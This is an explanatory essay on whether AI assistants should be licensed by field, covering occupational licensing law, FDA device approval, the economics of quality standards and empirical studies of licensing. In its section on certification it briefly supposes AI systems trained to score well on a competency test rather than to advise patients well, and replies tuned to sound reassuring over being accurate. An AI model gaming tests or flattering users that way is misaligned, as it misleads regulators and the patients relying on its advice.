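# Should AI assistants be licensed by field, as doctors and lawyers are?

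## What licensing is and what gating an AI assistant would mean

Every US state reserves the practice of medicine and law for people who hold a licence, which they earn through schooling and examinations and can lose for misconduct or incompetence. A general assistant (an AI chatbot that a company offers to the public for any subject) answers medical and legal questions without a licence. One response is competence gating, which would bar a company from offering its system's help in a field until the system had met a standard for that field. Whether this would protect people or mostly cut them off from help depends a good deal on the kind of gate. Most of the terms for describing gates come from the regulation of human occupations.

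A tenant in South Carolina who gets an eviction notice might ask a general assistant how to answer it. To help, the assistant has to use the dates on the notice, tell the tenant to request a hearing in time, and perhaps point out that the landlord gave notice improperly. A neighbour without a law licence who gave the same help, even for free, could be committing a crime. Law360, a legal news service, reports a maximum penalty of a $5,000 fine and five years in prison, though prosecutors can bring charges only if the state's highest court has already ruled that such conduct counts as practising law.

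The state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asked the South Carolina Supreme Court to let volunteers give tenants this help, and the court agreed to a pilot in *In re South Carolina NAACP Housing Advocate Program* (2024). Volunteers may confirm that a case exists, advise the tenant to request a hearing and explain how, and flag common defences, mostly about faulty notice. Although the advice is mostly to ask for a hearing, volunteers must first complete twelve hours of training, with a test after each of four modules and a final examination. Lawyers supervise them, and they must refer some tenants elsewhere, such as those without a written lease.

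Medical law is also broad. California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition without a certificate, and the penalties include a fine of up to $10,000. A friend who says "I'd stop taking that" could argue that they aren't treating anybody. That argument would be weaker for someone who answered such questions for strangers all day.

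### Four forms of occupational regulation

Registration is the lightest form of occupational regulation. Workers give the state their name, address and a description of their services, but do not have to prove any skill. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives construction contractors as a typical case.

Certification shows that a person has passed a test of competence, but people without it may still do the work. A medical assistant can earn the credential "Certified Medical Assistant" from a professional association, for example, but a clinic may hire assistants who don't have it. Under title protection, anyone may do the work, but the law allows only people who have met the state's criteria to use the title. The governors' association lists dental assistants among the occupations that states regulate this way.

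Under licensure, only people with a license may do the work or use the professional title. Licensure covers doctors, nurses and dentists, and it usually involves continuing education, regular renewal and a board that can discipline practitioners or expel them from the profession.

The ranking is only approximate, because certification, though optional, can have stricter requirements than compulsory registration. Job titles don't reliably show which kind of regulation applies either. A "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a nursing home, so that certificate is effectively a licence. A registered nurse also holds a licence, according to a Minnesota House guide to health occupations.

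To choose among these forms, Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR, 2025) first asks what harm a well-meaning but untrained person would probably do in the job. Its staff look at how likely, severe and permanent the harm would be, how vulnerable the customers are, and whether customers can judge the quality of what they get. Then they ask who else oversees the work, such as an employer or a federal agency. The office also describes an intermediate option, an exemption it calls a "mini-license". In Utah, for example, a person with specified training may massage an animal without being a vet. South Carolina's eviction volunteers are in a similar position.

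Nebraska prefers licensure only when an occupation meets four conditions. The work must carry enough potential for harm, and practitioners must act too independently for close supervision. A general assistant that answers drug questions at midnight plausibly meets both. The state must also be able to define the scope of practice clearly, and the acts in it must not be mostly things that people regard as open to everyone. Those two conditions are harder for an assistant to meet, because relatives, librarians and websites have long explained what a pill is for or when a court form is due.

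### Scope of practice, and information versus advice

A scope of practice is the list of tasks that a licence allows. Doing work reserved for licence holders without the licence is unauthorized practice. A single job can include both reserved and unreserved tasks. In South Carolina, for example, a person who is not a lawyer may search public records for a property sale, but may not give an opinion on what the records mean unless a lawyer reviews and signs the report.

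The most important boundary for questions put to a chatbot is between general information and advice for one person. New York's courts define legal practice to include "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients". The state gives people sued over a debt a one-page form with boxes to tick. In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, the nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to give defendants free advice on whether to respond and which boxes applied to them. Both sides accepted that this would be unauthorized practice. However, anyone in New York may publish a guide to the same form, because a guide is not directed at a particular client.

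Court clerks have to distinguish legal information from legal advice every day. Under the test in Greacen's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022), they may answer questions that begin with who, what, when, where or how, but not "should" or "whether" questions. So a clerk can explain how to raise an issue with the judge, but not whether raising it is wise. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia have adopted guidance based on this distinction. However, Greacen designed the test to keep courts impartial between two parties, and a company that runs a chatbot has no such duty. Some cases are also hard to classify. The State of Indiana's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, a guide for court staff, treats choosing a form for somebody as legal advice in some areas of law, though usually it is not.

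By either standard, much of what a general assistant does is advice, because users supply their own dates, doses and diagnoses, and the reply depends on them. A conversation can begin with what a drug does and turn, three messages later, to whether a particular patient should keep taking it, with nothing to mark the point where information became advice. A legislature could easily write a rule that allowed information and banned advice, but enforcing it would be much harder.

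### Where a gate could sit

A licence applies to a person, but a rule for an AI system could apply to several different parts of it, and would block very different things depending on which part it applied to. For example, a seventy-year-old woman who feels dizzy on a heart drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly might ask a general assistant whether she can stop taking it.

| Where the gate sits | What the rule demands | What happens to her question |
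|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The developer proves the model competent in medicine before any product may use it there | No product built on that model may answer her, and her doctor loses any tool built on it too |
| Finished product | The company proves the competence of the product as the public will use it | The general assistant must decline; an approved medication app may answer, even if it runs on the same model |
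| Single function | The company proves each kind of task separately | The assistant may explain the drug and the danger of stopping suddenly, but may not tell her what to do |
| Deploying organisation | Whoever offers the system needs approval | Her clinic's website may answer; a shopping site with the same software may not |
| User's credentials | Only professionals get medical answers | Her pharmacist gets a reply and she does not |
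| Title | The company may not call its product a doctor | She gets a full answer from anything that goes by another name |

Gating the model is the least precise of these options because it applies regardless of what people build on the model. Gating the title wouldn't change the advice, though it might make a user trust it less. Gating by credentials would require companies to check who is using the assistant. Gating by function is closest to a scope of practice, and it allows for tiers, meaning levels of permitted activity from general information up to acting without human review. But it also requires distinguishing information from advice, which is difficult.

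The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, leans towards regulating the finished product. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices built on AI that generates text, images or other content. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency wants to evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model (the general model underneath) on its own. Model developers could voluntarily file technical information with the agency, but a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The company selling the device would still have to show that it was safe and effective.

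Where the gate is placed also affects who is responsible for mistakes. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reported that groups representing health care providers have lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how such devices perform. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) sketches the reverse, a credential whose holder would be strictly liable for any AI output they signed. Lovén also suggests certifying the whole workflow of human and machine together.

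### Device approval compared with licensing

American medicine therefore already has a gate for products, but it works differently from a licence. A manufacturer tells the FDA what a device is for, such as flagging a possible bleed on a head scan, and supplies evidence that it does that job. The authorisation covers that stated use. A medical board examines a person on a sample of medicine and then lets them treat any patient. It relies on the doctor's judgement, including about when to refer a patient to someone else, and on its own power to revoke the licence. There is no federal equivalent of device approval for legal software.

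The device approach has worked well enough for narrow software. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, count more than 1,000 AI tools that the FDA has cleared, mostly for well-defined tasks, and argue that a licensing model would suit general systems better. For ordinary software, the FDA has relied on trying a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. But a general system accepts any sentence and may word its reply differently each time, and the agency concedes that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing to be practical. A company that sells a chatbot for everything also has not stated an intended medical use that anyone could test. In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

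The FDA's tentative approach to assessing AI devices borrows from licensing. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, and the manufacturer would then confirm its performance in clinical settings. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the standard for comparison might be a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice, which are quite different standards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is not convinced that much has changed and sees the two steps as new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do.

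The paper is a long way from a rule, and Covington, a law firm, thinks formal policy could be months or years off. The paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do any of this, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among lawyers about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The paper also doesn't settle which AI functions count as medical devices, a gap highlighted in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For a general assistant, this second question matters most, because an AI product that is not a device does not go through FDA review.

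### Harm from bad advice, and access cost

The case for any gate is that bad advice can cause harm. The woman with the heart drug might suddenly stop taking it, or the tenant might miss a deadline. South Carolina's judges warned that people without training are more likely to give wrong advice and that tenants facing eviction are especially vulnerable to the consequences, and this reasoning extends easily to software.

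The case against licensing is that people are harmed when a rule removes a source of help and they get help later or not at all. More than 99% of defendants in South Carolina eviction cases have no lawyer. In New York's debt cases, between 70% and 90% of defendants never appear and lose by default, some of them over money they do not owe. OPLR accounts for this harm in its reviews because it holds that excessive regulation reduces the supply of practitioners and raises prices while benefiting those already in the trade.

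The size of each harm depends on what the person would have done otherwise. If the woman can ring a pharmacist within the hour, blocking the chatbot does her little harm and may prevent a great deal. If a tenant would otherwise miss the court hearing, even a mediocre answer that mentions it is probably an improvement. The South Carolina court accepted that the need was real but did not accept need alone as a sufficient reason. Before approving the pilot, it asked whether the NAACP would share its data, which will include how many tenants requested a hearing and what happened in their cases.

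## The economic theory for and against licensing

Economists who defend licensing usually start from the problem that buyers can't tell good work from bad. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly such a market can fail, using the example of second-hand cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad one) but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of middling cars stop selling too. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

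Akerlof lists several remedies for uncertainty about quality. A seller can offer a guarantee, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. Licensing is another remedy, and Akerlof's examples are doctors, lawyers and barbers. Guarantees and brands probably work less well for advice than for cars, because a patient who recovers may never learn that the treatment did nothing, and a tenant who loses in court may never learn that there was a good defence.

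Arrow had explained medical licensing in a similar way in 1963. Patients can't judge a treatment themselves or insure against its failure, so they want assurance beforehand, which strict entry requirements are meant to provide. Arrow noted that the state could license people for some medical activities and not others. The all-or-nothing licence is arguably too lax about complicated specialist treatment and too strict about minor skills. But graded licensing might be much harder to enforce, and restricting an AI system function by function has the same difficulty.

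### A market with a minimum standard

Suppose advisers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1. An adviser of quality q gives up q by taking on a client, because better advisers have better uses for their time. The client values the advice at 1.5q, so each consultation creates a gain of 0.5q. If every adviser saw a client, the gains would add up to 0.25. But clients can't see the quality of any one adviser, only the average of those on offer. Akerlof's example has the same proportions.

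At a price p, only advisers with a quality below p are willing to work. Their average quality is p/2, so a client will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is always less than p. At a price of 0.80, for instance, the average adviser is worth only 0.60 to a client. If the price drops to 0.60, the best advisers leave and the average adviser is worth only 0.45. The market doesn't settle at any price, so trade collapses.

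Now suppose the state bans every adviser whose quality is below 1/3. At a price of 1, all the remaining advisers are willing to work. Their average quality is 2/3, halfway between 1/3 and 1, and clients value that at 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, which equals the price. Two thirds of all advisers now trade, with an average gain of 0.5 × 2/3, or 1/3, so the total gain is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. The ban therefore recovers almost nine tenths of the possible gains.

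With a floor of 0.8, the remaining advisers average 0.9 in quality, and clients will pay up to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. But only a fifth of the advisers are left, so the total gain is 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.09. A floor can also be too low. At 0.2, the price settles at 0.60, and advisers with quality above 0.60 still stay away.

| Floor | Advisers who trade | Average quality | Price | Total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
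| None | Nobody | – | – | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The prices assume that there are plenty of clients, who bid up to what the average adviser is worth to them.

Leland worked out the general theory in 1979 and concluded that minimum standards raise welfare (the total value to buyers and sellers together) in a number of cases, though they are not generally the best remedy. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's walk-through of the model, a low standard always helps when buyers know nothing about individual sellers, but as the standard rises, the loss of supply eventually outweighs the gain in quality. Licensing does the most good where quality matters a lot to buyers, where they would not buy much less if the price rose, and where extra quality costs little to provide. In the blog's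 view, medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the last.

Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In the example, raising the floor from 1/3 to 0.8 raises the price from 1 to 1.35, so an adviser of quality 0.9, who used to make a profit of 0.10 on each client, now makes 0.45. Average profit among practising advisers rises from 0.33 to 0.45, even though total gains fall by more than half. The competent advisers between 1/3 and 0.8 lose out, but they are no longer members of the profession. In Leland's fuller model, clients also pay more because advisers are scarcer, which gives the profession another reason to limit its numbers.

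The example treats quality as fixed, but practitioners can choose how much to learn and how careful to be. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) models a licence as a minimum investment in training. This helps with moral hazard, the temptation to cut corners when the customer won't notice. Presumably, a well-trained doctor finds it easier to do the job properly and so saves less by doing it badly.

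Shapiro's result has two limits. First, licensing tends to benefit customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who would rather pay less. Second, it can raise total welfare only when customers can't observe how much training a practitioner has. If they can observe it, compulsory training makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

### Friedman and Stigler

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) denied that customers' ignorance justifies licensing. He argued that if people can't judge a practitioner, a certifier can supply the missing information, and anyone who still prefers an uncertified practitioner has made an informed choice. Certification also limits how much certified practitioners can charge, because customers will switch to uncertified ones if the price gap grows too wide. Friedman did take seriously the argument that licensing protects third parties,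 for example from an epidemic started by a bad doctor's mistakes.

Friedman chose medicine as the main example because the case for licensing is stronger there than in most fields. At the time, nearly every state licensed only graduates of approved medical schools, and a council of the American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, decided which schools to approve. The profession could therefore limit its numbers before anyone took a licensing exam. During the Great Depression, the council wrote to the schools saying they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years than in the previous five.

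Friedman thought that most doctors who supported such policies sincerely wanted high standards. But a profession tends to look only at the quality of the work its members do. Friedman tells of a meeting where a critic of strict admission rules for lawyers asked whether carmakers should be forbidden to sell anything worse than a Cadillac. A member of the audience liked the comparison and said that the country couldn't afford anything but Cadillac lawyers. Friedman's answer is that average quality must also count people who get no help or get it from someone untrained, which is the same idea as access cost. Leaving them out overstates the quality of help the public gets.

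Instead of licensing doctors, Friedman would have let anyone practise medicine, as long as they were liable for fraud and negligence. He guessed that large medical firms would then have developed, with reputations to protect and enough expertise to judge the doctors they hired. An AI company with a famous assistant resembles such a firm in some ways. But liability is essential to Friedman's proposal, and it is much less settled for AI than for doctors.

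Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), went further and argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. A rule that keeps newcomers out is worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Stigler's examples include the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

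Industries also want the state to restrict substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to restrict margarine. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. That difference is hard to explain by road safety.

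Producers win these contests because each has a lot at stake. A barber will travel to the state capital to argue about barbering rules, but a customer who gets a haircut once a month won't. Stigler expected occupations to get licences earlier where they were large and concentrated in cities, and later where they faced organised customers. Vets, for example, were licensed later in states with a lot of livestock, where many farmers hired vets.

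This evidence is fairly weak. Most of Stigler's estimates for individual occupations were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. An essay in ProMarket calls the analysis crude. Arrow found the monopoly explanation much less convincing than the simple one, because doctors could not have obtained such strict rules without public pressure. Both explanations could apply to the same licence, since the public may demand a minimum standard and the profession may then decide how strict it is. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that licensing, in occupations that states treat differently, destroys on average 12% of the value the occupation creates, which suggests that many of these standards are too strict or unnecessary.

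### How the arguments change for AI

In the worked example, good advisers leave because their time is limited and they can earn more elsewhere. A company can use the same AI system both to answer medical questions and to write software, so a low price for medical advice gives it little reason to withdraw its best system from medicine. Akerlof's mechanism is therefore weaker for AI. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, Metzger found that Leland's conclusions depend on this kind of assumption and fail if better suppliers give up less by serving the market than worse ones do. A developer whose newest system is both better and cheaper to run than its old ones might be in that position.

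Shapiro's concern about investment looks stronger. Users who can't tell whether a dose is right won't pay extra for a system that gets it right, so a company earns little by investing in medical accuracy. It may earn more by making replies fluent and reassuring, because users can judge those qualities for themselves.

Losing supply to a minimum standard also matters less with AI. If a state excludes four fifths of its doctors, most patients lose their doctor, but if it excludes four fifths of AI systems, the rest can serve everybody at little extra cost. Friedman's complaint that strict standards reduce the amount of care is therefore much weaker for AI as long as some systems pass, though it applies in full if none can. The main remaining danger of having few systems is that their providers could charge for something that used to be free.

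Medicine fails only one of Leland's conditions, that extra quality be cheap to provide, and AI may meet it. A company pays for an improvement once and every user gets it, so the cost per consultation is low. But people who ask a free assistant about a rash might not pay $20 to ask, which makes licensing more harmful if it raises prices.

An AI system can repeat the same error with many users, which complicates the comparison with doctors. If doctors and an AI system both give dangerous advice once in 10,000 consultations, each will average about 100 dangerous answers per million. The doctors will make a variety of mistakes, while the system might make almost none for months and then, after a faulty update, give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks about one drug. The expected harm is the same, but the company might not be able to compensate so many people at once, which undermines Friedman's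 reliance on liability. If thousands of those users arrive at emergency rooms in the same week, other patients suffer too, which is the kind of third-party harm that Friedman accepted as a possible ground for licensing. However, a repeated error is easier to find, and the company needs to fix it only once.

AI differs most from a human profession in how extensively it can be tested. An examining board can ask a doctor a few hundred questions, while a laboratory could test an AI system on 100,000 cases. If the test cost $1 million and the system went on to answer 100 million questions, testing would cost one cent per answer. Cheap testing makes licensing more practical, but it probably strengthens the argument for certification more, because a published result reduces the ignorance that was supposed to justify licensing.

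Developers of good systems would also have a reason to take a voluntary test. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) explains that the best sellers get certified so that buyers stop treating them as average. This lowers the average quality of the remaining sellers, and the best of those then want a certificate too. In the worked example, a free and perfectly accurate certificate would let every adviser trade at a price that matched their quality, for total gains of 0.25, slightly more than the best floor can achieve. If each certificate cost 0.10, only advisers with quality above 0.2 would buy one and the gains would fall to 0.16, so the very low cost of certification per AI consultation matters.

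Shapiro warns that certification can lead sellers to overinvest in signaling their quality. For AI, this could mean training a system to score well on the test rather than to advise patients well. Theory can't establish whether a given test predicts safe advice, and a test that doesn't has little value even if it is cheap to run.

Updates make traditional licences less effective. Arrow acknowledged in a footnote that medical licences guarantee training but not good performance as medicine changes, and Friedman made the same complaint about examinations that doctors had passed decades earlier. An AI system can change within weeks. A regulator could require a new test after each update, but users would then have to wait for improvements, including fixes for dangerous errors. Without new tests, the approval would soon apply only to a version that nobody was using.

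### Who might capture an AI gate

Doctors and lawyers have the same motive butter producers had, since AI assistants can replace some of what they sell. They would gain from a minimum standard that no AI system could meet, or from a rule that a professional must approve every answer. Such rules can waste skilled workers' time even without AI. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Arrow complains that licensing laws lead to doctors doing tasks that need only a fraction of their training, and he imagines private immunisation centres that might operate without doctors.

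Large AI companies would prefer licensing standards that they could meet and their rivals couldn't. If approval in one field costs $20 million, a company with 100 million users pays 20 cents per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users pays $200 per user. If developers must repeat the process for ten fields and after every major update, the start-up will probably give up. Human licensing doesn't have quite this effect, because every doctor pays for their own licence and can see only so many patients. An AI company pays a fixed cost of entry and can then serve an almost unlimited number of users, so the capture argument is stronger for AI.

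Some of Stigler's other observations suggest the opposite. Governments often favor small firms when they hand out privileges. Under the original American quotas on oil imports, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Legislators might similarly exempt small AI developers from licensing, although that could exempt the least careful systems. Some rivals are also hard to exclude. Stigler mentions car-pooling, which bus companies could not easily stop. Models that people download and run on their own computers would be similarly hard to stop.

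The theory also suggests that licensing would most restrict people who ask a free assistant about a drug or an eviction notice, because they are scattered and, like the barbers' customers, unlikely to turn up at a hearing. Hospitals, law firms and insurers that buy AI tools are organised and would lobby against rules that made those tools more expensive.

### When a ban reduces harm

The trade-off between bad advice and lost access can be written as a formula. Let f be the share of users who see a professional once they lose the assistant, and suppose that the rest get no help. H is the expected harm to one person, including harm from delay and expense as well as from bad advice. With the assistant, each user faces a harm of H_AI. After a ban, the average is f × H_pro + (1 − f) × H_none. The ban reduces harm if this average is below H_AI, which rearranges to:

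f(H_AI − H_pro) > (1 − f)(H_none − H_AI)

Licensing reduces total harm if it prevents more harm among people who see a professional instead than it adds among people who then get no help.

Suppose the harm is 10 with the assistant, 5 with a professional and 14 with no help. Each person who switches from the assistant to a professional is better off by 5, and each person left without help is worse off by 4. If a fraction f switch and the rest go without help, total harm falls only if 5f exceeds 4(1 − f), so f must exceed 4/9, or about 44%.

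Whether a ban reduces harm depends on the values assumed. If the assistant improves so that its harm is 7, a ban reduces harm only if more than 78% of users see a professional instead. If the harm of going without help is 11 rather than 14, only slightly worse than using the assistant, 17% is enough. A ban can't reduce harm if the assistant is at least as safe as a professional, and it always does if using the assistant is worse than going without help.

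The same ban can also help some people and harm others. With the original numbers, a ban lowers average harm from 10 to 6.8 among well-insured patients, if perhaps 80% of them would see a doctor. In a group where only 10% would see one, it raises average harm to 13.1. South Carolina's tenants almost never have a lawyer, so the share who would see one might be about 1%. A ban would then help them only if the harm from the assistant were above 13.9, which is almost as high as the harm from having no advice.

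The rule overstates the case for a ban because it leaves out two things people do. Some users would respond to a ban by turning to a worse assistant that escaped it, and some see a doctor because the assistant told them to.

Certification changes the calculation because it leaves some assistants available. Suppose the average harm of 10 comes from two groups of systems with equal numbers of users, a better group with a harm of 7 and a worse one with a harm of 13. Suppose also that 20% of people who lose all access to an assistant would see a professional. The results then depend on which systems the rule excludes and whether users can still reach the better ones.

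| Rule | What users do | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Half use better systems and half use worse ones | 10.0 |
| Ban on all assistants | 20% see a professional and 80% get nothing | 12.2 |
| Certification | 60% of those using worse systems switch to better ones | 8.2 |
| Licensing, approved systems stay free | Everyone uses a better system | 7.0 |
| Licensing, approved systems charge a fee | A third of users stop, and 20% of those see a professional | 8.7 |
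| Licensing with the same fee and a useless test | The same third stop, and the rest use systems no better than before | 10.7 |

Licensing does best when the test works and the approved systems stay free. If a fee drives away a third of users, certification does better even though many people ignore it. A useless test does little harm under certification, because people can keep using the same systems, but under licensing they lose access and gain nothing.

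A certificate could still do harm by persuading people to skip the doctor. In this example, certification reduces harm by 1.8 per existing user, while each person who switches from a professional to a better assistant adds 2. Certification would therefore increase total harm only if it led more than nine people to switch for every ten existing users. Each new user it attracted who would otherwise have had no help would reduce the total by 7.

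## What studies of licensed occupations found on quality, price and employment

A rule that takes away AI advice reduces harm only if the remaining help is much better and enough people still get it. Economists have studied how licensing affects quality and access in human occupations, mostly in the United States, where states often license the same job differently.

### How researchers compare licensing rules

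Comparing licensed workers with unlicensed ones shows little about the effects of licensing. Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022) uses survey data in which licensed workers earn about 30% more than unlicensed ones. But the licensed workers are also older and better educated, so many of them would probably have earned more even without a licence.

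Researchers therefore look at the same occupation under different rules. Some compare places, such as Minnesota, where dental assistants need a licence, and Wisconsin, where they don't. Others compare a state before and after it passes a law. The more convincing studies do both. Suppose a state starts licensing midwives, and deaths in childbirth fall from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births. In a neighbouring state without such a law, they fall from 690 to 640. The rate would probably have fallen by about 50 in the first state anyway, so researchers credit the law with only the other 50.

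This method assumes that the two states would have changed in the same way without the licence. If the first state was also cleaning up its water and milk, the estimated effect of the licence will include lives saved by those improvements. Customers can also differ between states. If people in strict states own bigger houses, painters will charge more per job there whatever the rules are.

A licence can also change whose results appear in the data. If higher fees drive the poorest patients away from dentists, the dentists' records may improve even as the town's dental health gets worse. Studies of a whole population's health avoid this problem because they include people who went without help, whom studies of satisfied customers leave out.

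### Wages, employment and the value of the work

Kleiner and Soltas used a government survey of about 625,000 workers from 2015 to 2018 and left out occupations that every state licenses. Dispensing opticians, who supply glasses from somebody else's prescription, are typical of those that remained, with 21 states licensing them and 29 not. Legal definitions of occupations rarely match the survey's job categories, so they measured licensing by the share of workers in each state and occupation who said they had a government licence. They then tested whether an occupation differed in states where that share was unusually high.

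The table gives their estimates of what happens when an occupation goes from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed. The last column covers alternative comparisons, such as those limited to states in the same region or to similar occupations.

| Outcome | Main estimate | Range in alternative comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wages | 15% higher | 12% to 17% higher |
| Weekly hours per worker | 3% longer | 2% to 3% longer |
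| Number of workers | 29% lower | 8% to 32% lower |
| Education | 0.4 years more | 0.3 to 0.5 years more |
| Start of work in the occupation | 1.1 years later | 0.6 to 1.2 years later |

The employment estimate is the least stable, and the 8% figure is not statistically significant. Workers aged 25 or under account for much of the fall, with their employment dropping by nearly half.

To judge whether these changes are worthwhile, the authors model a licence as time a worker must spend in training before earning anything. Training may improve the work, and it may also deter people who were never very committed to the job, which customers might value too. Since nobody can observe the value of quality directly, the authors need another way to tell whether workers and customers each gain.

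The number of people who choose a licensed occupation indicates whether licensing has made it more or less attractive to workers. If higher wages fully made up for the required training, as many people would enter as before. Fewer do, so the occupation has become less attractive. Total spending on the service indicates whether customers benefit. They will shift spending to it from other services if quality rises by more than the price, and spend less on it if the price rises by more than quality. This second measure works only if customers can switch between services fairly easily, which is an assumption based on earlier research.

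On these tests, licensing destroys an average of 12% of occupational surplus, the total value that workers and customers get from trade in the occupation's services. Workers bear about 70% of the loss, because higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Customers bear the other 30%, because the amount they are willing to pay rises by only about 80% of the price increase. If a $100 job now costs $115, for instance, the customer values the improvement at about $12 and ends up about $3 worse off. The estimated loss to customers could be due to chance.

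Workers already in an occupation are often exempt from a new licence's requirements. Only later entrants then have to meet them, which may explain why established workers support rules that make the occupation less attractive overall.

The 12% figure is fairly uncertain because it depends on how readily workers change occupations and customers change services. Other plausible assumptions about this give losses of between 8% and 22%. Some licensed workers also say in the survey that they have no licence (only 83% of lawyers report one), which probably exaggerates the effects a little. The figure also applies poorly to AI, because most of the loss comes from years that people spend training instead of working. An AI system's developer would instead have costs from testing and delay.

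The results for customers are more relevant, and they look better for licensing in occupations that most states license. Licensing adds almost nothing to what customers will pay in occupations that hardly any state licenses. If the trend continues to occupations that every state licenses, such as doctors, lawyers and barbers, licensing adds about 50% there, enough to make it worthwhile. But this extrapolates beyond the occupations in the data, and Kleiner and Soltas call their main findings "uninformative" about doctors and lawyers.

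The model also measures the benefit of licensing by what customers are willing to pay, so it ignores harm to third parties and customers' own mistakes. By the paper's calculation, these overlooked benefits would have to be about as large as the value customers put on the training to reverse its conclusion, which the paper finds implausible for occupations like opticians. It seems more plausible for medical advice, which patients often can't judge.

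European evidence also suggests that licences keep some people out of work they could do. According to Pagliero's *Occupational Licensing in the EU*, 22% of workers in the EU need a licence, and the share of foreign-born workers is about a third lower in licensed jobs. The share is no lower among workers with voluntary certificates, which also raise wages. The gap disappears for doctors, nurses and other professions whose qualifications EU countries recognise automatically. Automatic recognition may matter for AI in the United States, where a company could otherwise face separate approvals in fifty states.

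### Dentists, teachers and home repairs

Prices and wages are easier to measure than quality, and the evidence on quality is mixed. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns for less licensing, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, which also argues for less, have each listed studies on quality. Their lists are useful for finding studies, but their classification of results as positive or negative needs some caution.

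In one of the best-known studies, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits. Those who had grown up in the states with the strictest licensing rules for dentists had no better teeth than those from states with looser rules, but basic dental work cost more in the strict states. Strict rules might still have improved dentists' work, with the benefit offset by families who skipped visits because of the higher fees. The study compares strict licensing with looser licensing, so it can't show what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry.

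In teaching, "certification" usually means a licence, because public schools generally require it. Angrist and Guryan (2004) studied states that made teachers pass a test and, according to Pagliero, found that testing went with higher pay but not with better-educated teachers. Education is an indirect measure of quality, since a teacher with an ordinary degree may teach very well. Pupils' test scores are a more direct measure, but the evidence from them conflicts even within one city. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of earlier research, lists one 2008 study of New York City, by Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, as finding no effect of certification on scores, and another, by Boyd and colleagues, as finding a positive effect.

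Average scores can also hide some effects of licensing. Larsen found that stricter licensing of teachers made pupils' results more unequal and that the gains went mostly to high-income areas. The requirements may have kept some good teachers out of the profession.

A licence may also fail to improve quality because its examination is poor. California's examination for building contractors hardly changed over 11 years, and half of it stayed the same. Maurizi, who studied it in 1980, found that some applicants used old questions to pass without learning the trade (recounted in Smith, Freeman and Caldwell, *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?*, Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2018).

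The most detailed data come from an American website where people hire painters, electricians and other home-service workers. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests on the site in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*. Workers could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge once it had checked the document, typically about six days later. Because the delay was more or less random, the researchers could isolate the badge's effect by comparing the same worker just before and just after it appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to the worker's chance of being hired, although a first customer review did.

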